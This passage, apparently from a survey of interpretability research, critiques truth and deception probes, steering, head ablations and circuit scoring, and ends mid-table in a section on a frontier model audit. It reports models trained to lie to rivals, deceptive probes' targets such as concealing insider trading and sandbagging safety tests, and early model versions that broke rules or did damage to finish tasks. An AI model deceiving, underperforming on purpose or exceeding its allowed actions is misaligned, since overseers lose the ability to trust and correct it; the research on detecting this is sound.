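A probe's direction may combine many features, only some of which the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a published truth direction in Gemma 2 9B. Even when they instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

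They used an SAE with 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features once by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i}\big(\text{logit}(\text{True}) - \text{logit}(\text{False})\big)\right|\right].$$

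The two rankings overlapped little, sharing 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. By chance, the two top-200 lists would share between two and three features. The correlation between the full rankings was 0.10.

The researchers then ablated features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations had not destroyed its ability to give a valid answer. As more shared features were removed, the flip rate peaked at 31 percent and then fell to 10 percent, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

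The gap between 27 and 6 percent is the most favorable version of the result. When the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. The next table compares results for sets of 16 features, averaged over five samples of statements, with results for removing the whole probe direction.

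| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | entire score |

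Removing the truth direction flipped 18 percent of answers (last row), so the model does depend on it. The conflict is over individual features within that direction, because the features most aligned with the probe are mostly not the ones whose removal changes answers.

Much of that conflict comes from ranking features by the probe's weights alone. A feature can line up exactly with the probe yet almost never be active. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a selection method that accounted for activity when picking the features that contribute most to the probe's score. Only 3 of the 16 features it picked were among the 16 most aligned with the probe, and removing the 16 it picked flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. Observation thus identified the important features when it included activations as well as weights. The paper's title is broader than this result, as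 Tiwari and colleagues partly acknowledge in their conclusion.

Their interpretation of the shared features is less convincing. They argue that these 16 features account for two thirds of the direction's effect because removing them flips two thirds as many answers as removing the direction. But removing the features changes the probe's score by only about 5 percent. If answers flipped because the signal along the probe's direction was lost, such a small loss should have flipped far fewer. The shared features probably also contribute to other directions that affect the model's answers, which would explain how removing 54 of them could flip more answers than removing the probe direction.

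The flips did not make the model honest either. Across 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before the ablation and was right 40 percent of the time. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell to 33 percent. That drop implies that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. The ablation pushed the model toward "False" regardless of whether the statement was true, so using it to reduce deception would have made the model slightly less truthful.

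The study left out logistic regression because the probe's most important features changed with the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent as the penalty varied, but the top 30 features at the strongest penalty had almost nothing in common with those of the unpenalized probe (an overlap of 0.07, where 1 means identical sets). The features that such a probe relies on can therefore depend on a training setting as much as on the model, which affects any attempt to interpret a probe's weights.

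### A perfectly decodable bit that steering barely moved

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes what looks like a complete mismatch between probe and steering. Models played a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. Rewards favored telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The letter code for the answer changed on every trial, so the models couldn't learn to give one fixed letter. After training, Gemma 2 9B gave rivals the false answer every time, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation still read the true bit from the final layer with an AUC of 1.000.

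Steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even with a vector 1.35 times as long as the typical activation. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction doesn't affect the model's answers. The model never told rivals the truth without steering, so the experiment could detect an increase in truthful answers but not whether steering strengthened the lying.

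The steering vector may also have been too small. In Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the same game, steering with a vector 2.18 times the typical activation length raised truthful answers to 57 percent on trials where the bit was 1. Jayabahu didn't test vectors that large on Gemma. At that size the added vector outweighs the activation, so even a success is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Jayabahu also added the same vector on every trial, so the test can't distinguish a model that uses the truth from one that has merely become biased toward answering "1". Another experiment tried to ablate the truth direction, but the bit remained decodable afterwards, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that the model can do without the information.

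The model must use the bit somewhere, because it could not give the wrong answer to a two-way question every time without using the right one. The null steering result can therefore show at most that the model doesn't use this direction at this point in the network. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy that no later computation uses.

Jayabahu also trained a probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. This probe was a worse truth probe, but its direction steered the model better. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, steering with the better truth probe's direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 37 and 52 percent on trials where the bit was 1, while the ally-only direction moved it between 16 and 93 percent. Perhaps the ally-only direction is closer to the answer the model is about to give,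 and so closer to what later layers use.

### When the probe itself is weak

Steering can also fail because the direction is a bad estimate. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Their study concerns giving in to pressure rather than truth, but it raises the same question about probes. They took the mean difference between cases where the model gave in and cases where it kept its answer to the same question, and removed that direction at every layer.

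| Model | AUC of the direction | Change in abandoned answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the most accurate direction changed behavior, reducing the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer from 17.8 percent to 13.0 percent. The least accurate direction was still clearly better than chance, so a researcher relying only on a significance test would have counted it as a discovery.

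It is easy to see why accuracy could matter here. Suppose activations have $d$ coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and two classes differ on average by a vector $\Delta$. A difference of means from $n$ examples per class also contains sampling noise, so its cosine with the true direction is about

$$c = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + 2d/n}}.$$

The estimated direction, used as a probe, has an AUC of $\Phi(c\,\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Projecting it out removes a share $c^2$ of the difference along the true direction. With $\lVert\Delta\rVert = 2$, 3,600 coordinates and 75 examples per class, $c$ is 0.2, the AUC is 0.61 and the ablation removes 4 percent of the difference. With 1,800 examples per class, the AUC is 0.84 and the ablation removes half. Ablating a direction with an AUC of 0.61 could therefore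 fail to change the model's behavior even if the model relied entirely on the property.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but their evidence is only three data points. Each direction comes from a different model, and the models may differ in how they give in to pressure. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so its effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. A better test would degrade one model's direction, such as by fitting it on fewer questions, and check whether the effect of ablation shrinks.

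A high AUC doesn't guarantee that steering will work, as the secret-bit game showed, and steering sometimes works where a probe does poorly. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. A probe at the last token of the prompt barely predicted whether the reply would be deceptive, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53 (chance is 0.5), while a probe on the reply itself reached 0.93. Yet the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. Without steering, an AI judge scored the model's replies 49.7 out of 100 for leaving out important facts. Steering with a direction from these same scenarios lowered the score to 14.0 or raised it to 87.8, depending on the direction's sign.

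One possible explanation, based on the formula, is that an AUC near 0.5 can result either from a noisy estimate or from two classes that overlap, even with enough examples to estimate the small difference between them accurately. In the second case $c$ is close to 1, and the direction may steer well although it classifies single cases badly. The comparison isn't exact, because the reported probe used layer 35 while the steering vectors came from layers 19 to 32. Some of the suppression also came from disturbance alone, since random vectors turned 35 percent of fabricated replies honest, compared with 86 percent for the direction from these scenarios and 97 percent for one from instructed deception.

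### What deception detectors respond to

Deception is harder to label than truth, because a false statement may be a joke, a mistake or a line in a play. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published an influential deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers present a true fact as the model's own response, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a logistic regression on the activations to tell which prompt came before the fact. They leave out the last five tokens, so the text ends at a point like "The blue whale is the...", before the sentence has become true or false.

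Since the words of the reply are identical in both cases, the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the model's internal state. It is meant to detect an intention to deceive, and it reached AUCs above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. But the training data contain no lies, and the labels record only which prompt the model received, so a probe could fit the labels by detecting role-play or deception as a topic.

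Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of that prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. The layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3 percent. With the original wording, a probe had an AUC of 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697, but the researchers identified it as the best prompt only after seeing the results.

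Probes trained directly on each of ten test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Some of that performance may reflect quirks of each dataset, but it shows that the original probe's low scores don't mean its layer lacks information separating honest from deceptive answers.

In *Position*, Vansh Gupta and colleagues tested two of the Apollo probes on non-deceptive text. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to complete facts sarcastically, play a game of "wrong answers only", or recite a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. The probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 percent of these replies as deceptive. The false alarm rate stayed below 36 percent on translations and paraphrases of a deceptive reply. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, a probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96 percent of replies, while one trained on the paired prompts flagged 4 percent.

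Recital is the most telling case because an actor's line can match a real lie word for word, and a probe for intent should still distinguish them. The lower rate on translation suggests that deceptive content alone doesn't always trigger the probes. A simpler explanation is that the model added harmless remarks about its translation, which may have diluted the signal because the probe's score is averaged over the whole reply. The two results for the peasant show that probes built for the same purpose can track different things.

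### The wrong property or an unused one

These false alarms may occur because the probe tracks the wrong property, such as role-play instead of deception. Steering experiments test for a different fault, in which the probe tracks the right property in a form that the model doesn't use. A failed steering experiment doesn't show which fault a probe has, and a successful one doesn't rule out that the probe tracks the wrong property. In Marks and Tegmark, for example, steering along a direction for likely text changed the model's judgments of truth, although the direction didn't represent truth.

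A wrong property shows up only in cases where the candidate properties disagree. The game with allies and rivals makes this exact. On conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained there might have learned either. On conversations with rivals they are opposites, and the two possible AUCs must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1.$$

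In the reward-trained Gemma, Jayabahu's ally-only probe scored an average of 0.006 for truth but ranked the expected answers almost perfectly. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation, which had about twice as much training data, still detected the truth in the same activations. Someone who thought the ally-only probe measured truth might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide it. More testing on allies would not have exposed the problem, because for one version of the prompt, two probes that were both 100 percent accurate on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

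Researchers can find this fault without an intervention, and it matters for every use of the probe, even as an alarm. The other fault matters less for monitoring, since prediction doesn't require control. Detecting it takes an intervention with an accurately estimated direction, an adequate dose and a baseline that leaves room for both increases and decreases. In the secret-bit experiment on Gemma, the probe passed the test on rivals, but the baseline didn't leave room for both.

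It makes sense to check first whether a probe detects the wrong property, because otherwise a steering experiment may test a claim that nobody intended to make. The deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained on paired prompts like Apollo's may have detected the wrong property. Steering along the resulting direction changed whether the model called a transcript deceptive but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were. A direction for deception as a topic would produce this pattern, whereas steering along a direction that the model uses to decide whether to lie should have affected the replies.

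## Tracing a disagreement to its source

Two studies of the same component can contradict each other without either containing a mistake, because they measured different effects or removed slightly different components. For example, researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model that answers "slow" to the prompt "big: small, hot: cold, fast:" has worked out the task from the examples. Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that large models learn from examples almost as well without them.

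### The case for induction heads

To find induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the current token last time, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Let $A_h(i, j)$ be the attention that head $h$, while processing the $i$th token of the repeat, gives to the $j$th token of the whole sequence. The token that came next the first time is number $i + 1$, so the induction score of the head is

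$$\text{induction}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_h(i,\ i+1).$$

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

The score is observational and measures only where a head attends. The definition used by Olsson and colleagues also requires copying, which means that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head can score very differently on the two properties. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that seemed to help with translation scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying.

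Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss is low when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). It then jumped to about 0.4 nats within a short stretch of training, during which induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump, but they did when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough for induction.

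"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations that zeroed heads one at a time while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small models without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens. The ablations covered only models with up to six layers. For large models, the paper describes its evidence that induction heads produce most of this improvement as correlational.

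### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

Function vector heads, or FV heads, are a rival explanation. They carry a compact summary of the task instead of looking for an earlier match. Todd and colleagues showed that adding the summary for an antonym task to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

To score a head $a$, researchers first average its output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{a}^t$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average:

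$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is how strongly the model predicts the right answer $y$. A high score means this one head's average output partly restores the model's performance on the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent on both the induction score and the FV score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two scores still correlate, and in most models the top heads on one score were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

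They then mean-ablated between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples, on 19 tasks. Removing the top induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing the top FV heads. To find out how much of this damage came from heads with both roles, they repeated the experiment but skipped any head that ranked in the top 2 percent for the other role, a step they call exclusion. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still hurt it badly.

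The ranking method favored FV heads in this comparison. The FV score comes from an intervention on few-shot prompts, so it selects heads that can change few-shot answers, while the induction score comes from attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt measured FV scores on different tasks from those they used for testing, which keeps the ranking from fitting particular tasks but doesn't remove the general advantage. The comparison between induction heads and random heads is therefore more informative.

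### Why the studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the use of different metrics. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

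A metric that subtracts one loss from another can hide the damage an ablation does. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, an improvement of 0.4. If an ablation raises the two losses to 3.3 and 2.9, the improvement is still 0.4, though the model has become worse. If another ablation leaves the loss at token 50 unchanged and raises the loss at token 500 to 2.8, the improvement halves to 0.2, though this ablation did less damage at both tokens than the first.

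Something like this happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed 9 percent of the heads from models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the damage at each token position. When they removed FV heads, the damage mostly levelled off after the first few tokens. When they removed induction heads, it kept growing with position. A score that subtracts late loss from early loss will therefore be much more sensitive to the removal of induction heads.

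Yin and Steinhardt's other two explanations are that the two types of head are correlated and that their effects depend on model size. Because of the correlation, earlier ablations of induction heads also removed some heads that do FV work. Excluding those heads from the ablation corrects for this. In the smallest of the 12 models, the two types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models got larger. Someone who studied only small models would have had little reason to look for a second type of head.

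The metric and model size can't explain every conflicting result. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) also measured few-shot accuracy, using Llama-3-8B, which is larger than any of the 12 models. In one task, the model saw ten labelled sequences of letters and had to say whether a new one followed a pattern like "X H X H". It was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores lowered its accuracy to 59.7 percent, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9 percent.

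Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude FV heads, so the correlation may account for part of this drop. They also tried a narrower intervention that left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3 percent, so most of the damage came from losing that attention. But in a few-shot prompt the blocked tokens presumably include the examples' labels, and FV heads use those too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that in Pythia models, the FV heads that support the right answer give 34 to 52 percent of their attention to the labels.

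The task is probably another reason, because detecting a repetition is close to what induction heads do. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper on recalling lists in order, gives an even clearer case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally moved to the correct next item with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

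The result also depends on how a model is trained. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one "grown" from four layers by repeatedly copying layers, and with a "looped" one that runs a block of eight layers twice. All three trained on the same data in the same order. In each, FV heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads more for the improvement between early and late tokens, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Copying layers may explain this in the grown model, since ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

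Induction heads thus clearly matter for repeating sequences and for predicting tokens late in a text. But in ordinary models above 1 billion parameters, induction heads that are not also FV heads seem to contribute little to most few-shot language tasks. The question of whether induction heads drive in-context learning had no single answer because researchers were using "in-context learning" to refer to several abilities.

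### Five checks, in order

It is more efficient to rule out simpler faults before looking for subtle differences like these. The table lists the checks in a sensible order, since a failure at one makes the results of later ones hard to interpret.

| Check | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Is the intervention coded correctly? | The code changes something other than the chosen component. Discard the result, whether or not it showed an effect. |
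| Can the metric still move? | Performance is already near its minimum or maximum. Treat "no effect" as unknown until a finer measure agrees. |
| Do matched random components do the same? | They do as much damage. The experiment gives no reason to single out this component. |
| Does the effect hold on unseen data? | It shrinks or disappears. The component was partly selected by chance, or matters only for the original kind of input. |
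| Is it specific to the task? | Other tasks suffer as much. The component is useful in general, and the result doesn't show that it implements this behavior. |

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied all five checks to GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to repeat a sequence of four words. The first check revealed an error in existing code. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes all the heads. Removing a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers after it, which removes a slice of the combined output of all 12 heads.

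For example, suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the layer's output is $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$. If $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 3$, the output is $(3, -3)$. Removing the first head leaves the output unchanged, as it should, because that head contributed nothing. Zeroing the first output number instead gives $(0, -3)$, so the first head appears to matter.

In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the faulty and corrected methods were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The same was true of a smaller model, DistilGPT2. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's simple tests for it check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers before mixing, and that the output returns exactly to normal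 once the ablation is switched off.

The next check is whether accuracy could register the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying problems right and none of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on addition. An ablation could lower accuracy on copying only if it made another word the model's first choice. The average log-probability of the right word corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered that log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to a drop from 44 to 29 percent. After such a drop, the right word could easily still be the model's first choice, and accuracy would not change.

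But log-probabilities are not always the better guide. In one of Wang's experiments on Pythia-410M, removing a group of 11 FV heads lowered the right answer's average margin by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. A few large losses can outweigh many small gains in an average margin, while accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. Reporting both measures shows when they disagree.

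For the third check, Huang compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five. The random sets had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and sets drawn from the same layers as the five had an average effect of 0.051. None of them reached 0.412. Matching by layer is worthwhile because important heads are often concentrated in certain layers, as four of these five were in the first two. The main test of the novelty heads did not match by layer. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, a 2025 study of induction heads, does so by removing equal numbers of induction heads and random heads in each layer. A good control should also match the component in any other property that could explain its effect, as exclusion does for induction heads and a placebo direction does for steering.

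Removing a group of heads may have no more effect than removing a random group, even if the group contains important heads, because their effects can cancel. On another of Wang's tasks, removing eight FV heads that supported the right answer lowered its margin by 0.25 nats, and removing six that opposed it raised the margin by 0.29. Removing all 14 left the margin unchanged. The model was right only 54.6 percent of the time on this two-way choice, so its ability was weak, but opposite effects would cancel in the same way for a strong one. Measuring each head separately before grouping them would avoid the mistake of concluding that none of them matter.

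The fourth check tests whether the top heads were selected by chance. With 144 heads to choose from, the top five will usually look better on the data used to choose them than on other data. Huang therefore selected heads on half of the copying problems and measured their effects on the other half. The rankings in the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974, which rules out chance as the main explanation. But both halves consist of the same kind of four-word sequence, so the heads might matter less, or more, in ordinary prose.

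GPT-2 small failed only the last check. Removing the five heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt addition, but removing random sets of five heads produced a difference at least this large often enough to make the result inconclusive ($p = 0.078$). When Huang reran the experiment with 500 problems per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2 the difference was clear, at 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$). Addition is not an ideal comparison, because the model never gets it right but nearly always copies correctly, which makes the damage to the two tasks hard to compare. A task the model does moderately well would make a better control.

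Another reason to doubt that these five heads are GPT-2's copying mechanism is that three of them are in the first layer, where an induction head can't exist because it depends on a head in an earlier layer. They may do early processing that copying and many other tasks need. Their effect is real and much larger than that of random heads, but it doesn't establish what they do.

### Networks with a known mechanism

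To test whether an ablation method identifies the right components, researchers need networks in which they already know what those components are. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose in *InterpBench*. For each transformer, they assigned the steps of an explicit algorithm to particular heads and MLP layers. During training, they replaced a component's value on one input with its value on another, and penalized the network if its output differed from what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

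Components outside the intended mechanism could still affect the answer, so the researchers also swapped values in the unassigned components and penalized any change in the output. In the finished networks, only the assigned components had an effect when mean-ablated, but some unassigned ones also had an effect when zero-ablated.

The training method may explain this result. An unassigned component can still add the same constant on every input, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Mean ablation keeps that constant, while zero ablation removes it and can disrupt later layers that use it. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the result reflects a flaw in zero ablation or in their networks.

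In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks and four tasks in language models to test the scores researchers use to choose between proposed circuits. A circuit here is a set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behavior. To score one, researchers keep it intact, replace the signals from everything else, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues swapped parts of known circuits for others to make variants of equal size, then checked whether the variant with the better score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts.

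In a language-model task that requires completing a year with a later one, the score ranked the worse of two variants higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts. The rate rose to 53.4 percent when zeros were used instead. In those misranked pairs, the higher-ranked variant gave about 25 percentage points fewer correct answers on average. In one of the networks with a known mechanism, the score with zero replacement ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 71.7 percent of comparisons.

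These figures somewhat overstate the case against zeros. Geng and colleagues ran the final test on new prompts with replacement signals from other prompts, which favors scores obtained the same way. That advantage can't explain the errors made when both steps used the same kind of replacement. Those errors ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs in the ten known networks. Some may occur because the score compares whole probability distributions while the final test counts matching answers. For 100 pairs where the error persisted, the researchers also restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed 96 of the wrong preferences. Replacing the surrounding signals therefore contributed to the error in at least those 96 cases.

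A method that fails on InterpBench networks deserves little trust on larger ones. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because each InterpBench network runs only one algorithm, while a language model's heads often perform several functions, as induction and FV heads do.

### Predicting behavior on unseen inputs

An interpretation should also help predict what a model will do on inputs unlike those used to develop it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that sort strings of brackets into two classes. In training, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Strings such as "())(" reveal which rule it learned, because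 the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

The researchers looked only at attention on ordinary strings. In some models, a head reliably distinguished the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, attending mostly to those places or mostly to the rest. Such a head suggests that the model keeps track of nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, only 68 percent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

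Li and colleagues found that the attention sign ranked held-out models with an AUC of 0.85, while a simpler predictor based on the number of layers and a few training settings reached 0.95. For combinations of settings absent from the fitting data, however, the simpler predictor was barely better than chance (0.54), and the attention sign still reached 0.73. The attention patterns therefore contain some information about the rule a model has learned beyond what the settings provide.

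The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with the other, more common type followed it more. The presence of these more common heads had correctly predicted the rule, even though their attention made models follow it less. In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating the heads responsible for the pattern made almost no difference.

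These results support using observation to forecast behavior. But the forecasts relied on a large population of similar models, and the researchers could check how those models behaved on the new inputs. Researchers studying a single large model would have no such population from which to learn what an attention pattern predicts.

An ablation on familiar data can also mislead, as the bracket models show. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on the new ones. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string correlated only weakly (0.24). A researcher who tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones, though they did not test this directly.

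### Conflicts the checks cannot resolve

Heads with two roles complicate even a careful ablation. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and FV heads after about 16,000. Many FV heads started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt think induction may be a stepping stone to the FV mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may continue to do both. Ablating a head removes everything it does, and excluding it from the ablation leaves everything in place, so neither shows how much each role contributes. Measuring that would require intervening on only part of the head's output and knowing which part serves which role.

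A component may also have no fixed role across tasks. Wang followed one group of FV heads across tasks in Pythia-410M. The group opposed the right answer when the model had to infer a numerical rule or name capital cities, but supported it when the model had to give antonyms. An ablation on any one of these tasks can pass every check without showing what the group does on the others.

Other conflicts depend on what researchers choose to report. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, a 2026 study of models that predict steps in formal proofs, lists several of these choices. Researchers can report the smallest circuit that preserves the model's predictions or a larger one that includes supporting components. They can treat a head's query and key as one unit or two, and compare circuits by their connections or only by their heads. Two teams could therefore agree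 on every measurement and still disagree about whether two models use the same circuit. Further ablations cannot show which description is correct, but stating the choices would clear up the misunderstanding.

The checks are also better at exposing false positives than at confirming that a component is unused, because a correctly coded ablation with a sensitive metric can still show no effect if another component compensates for the ablated one.

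## A frontier model audit in which readings and steering were compared

Most of the experiments so far began with a chosen task and looked for its mechanism, but an audit of a new model often begins with unwanted behavior that nobody designed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes such an audit. Researchers read the model's activations during misbehavior and sometimes steered along the same directions. Anthropic published the card in April 2026 and gave only selected partners access to the model because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early versions occasionally broke rules or did damage to finish a task. The internal analyses used several of these versions, so the results may not hold for the final model, in which Anthropic believes such behavior is rarer and less severe.

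### Three ways to read the activations

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and recorded which of its features were active during an incident. They also built contrastive vectors, which are differences between mean activations, like the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark. An emotion vector comes from activations on stories about characters who feel that emotion. A persona vector comes from text by models prompted to act with different personalities. Both kinds can serve as probes or steering directions.

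The third method, the activation verbalizer, is a language model that receives a single activation in place of a word and describes it in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains one. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the activation $h$ from the description $z$ alone, and training reduces the average error

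$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

The more of the activation a description captures, the smaller this error can be. In the experiments, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. Training starts from summaries written by another Claude model, which keeps the text readable. The verbalizers still made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower that rate. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens. A verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

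SAE features take less compute to run, and Anthropic used them to monitor training. For each feature linked to a concept such as deception, researchers flagged transcripts in which the feature's peak activity was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. They discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, then examined the most worrying of the rest. This threshold flags about 1 percent of transcripts per feature even if nothing is wrong, so the method can identify kinds of misbehavior but can't measure how often they occur.

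The audit did not combine readings with interventions for every kind of behavior:

| Behavior | Main readings | Intervention reported |
|---|---|---|
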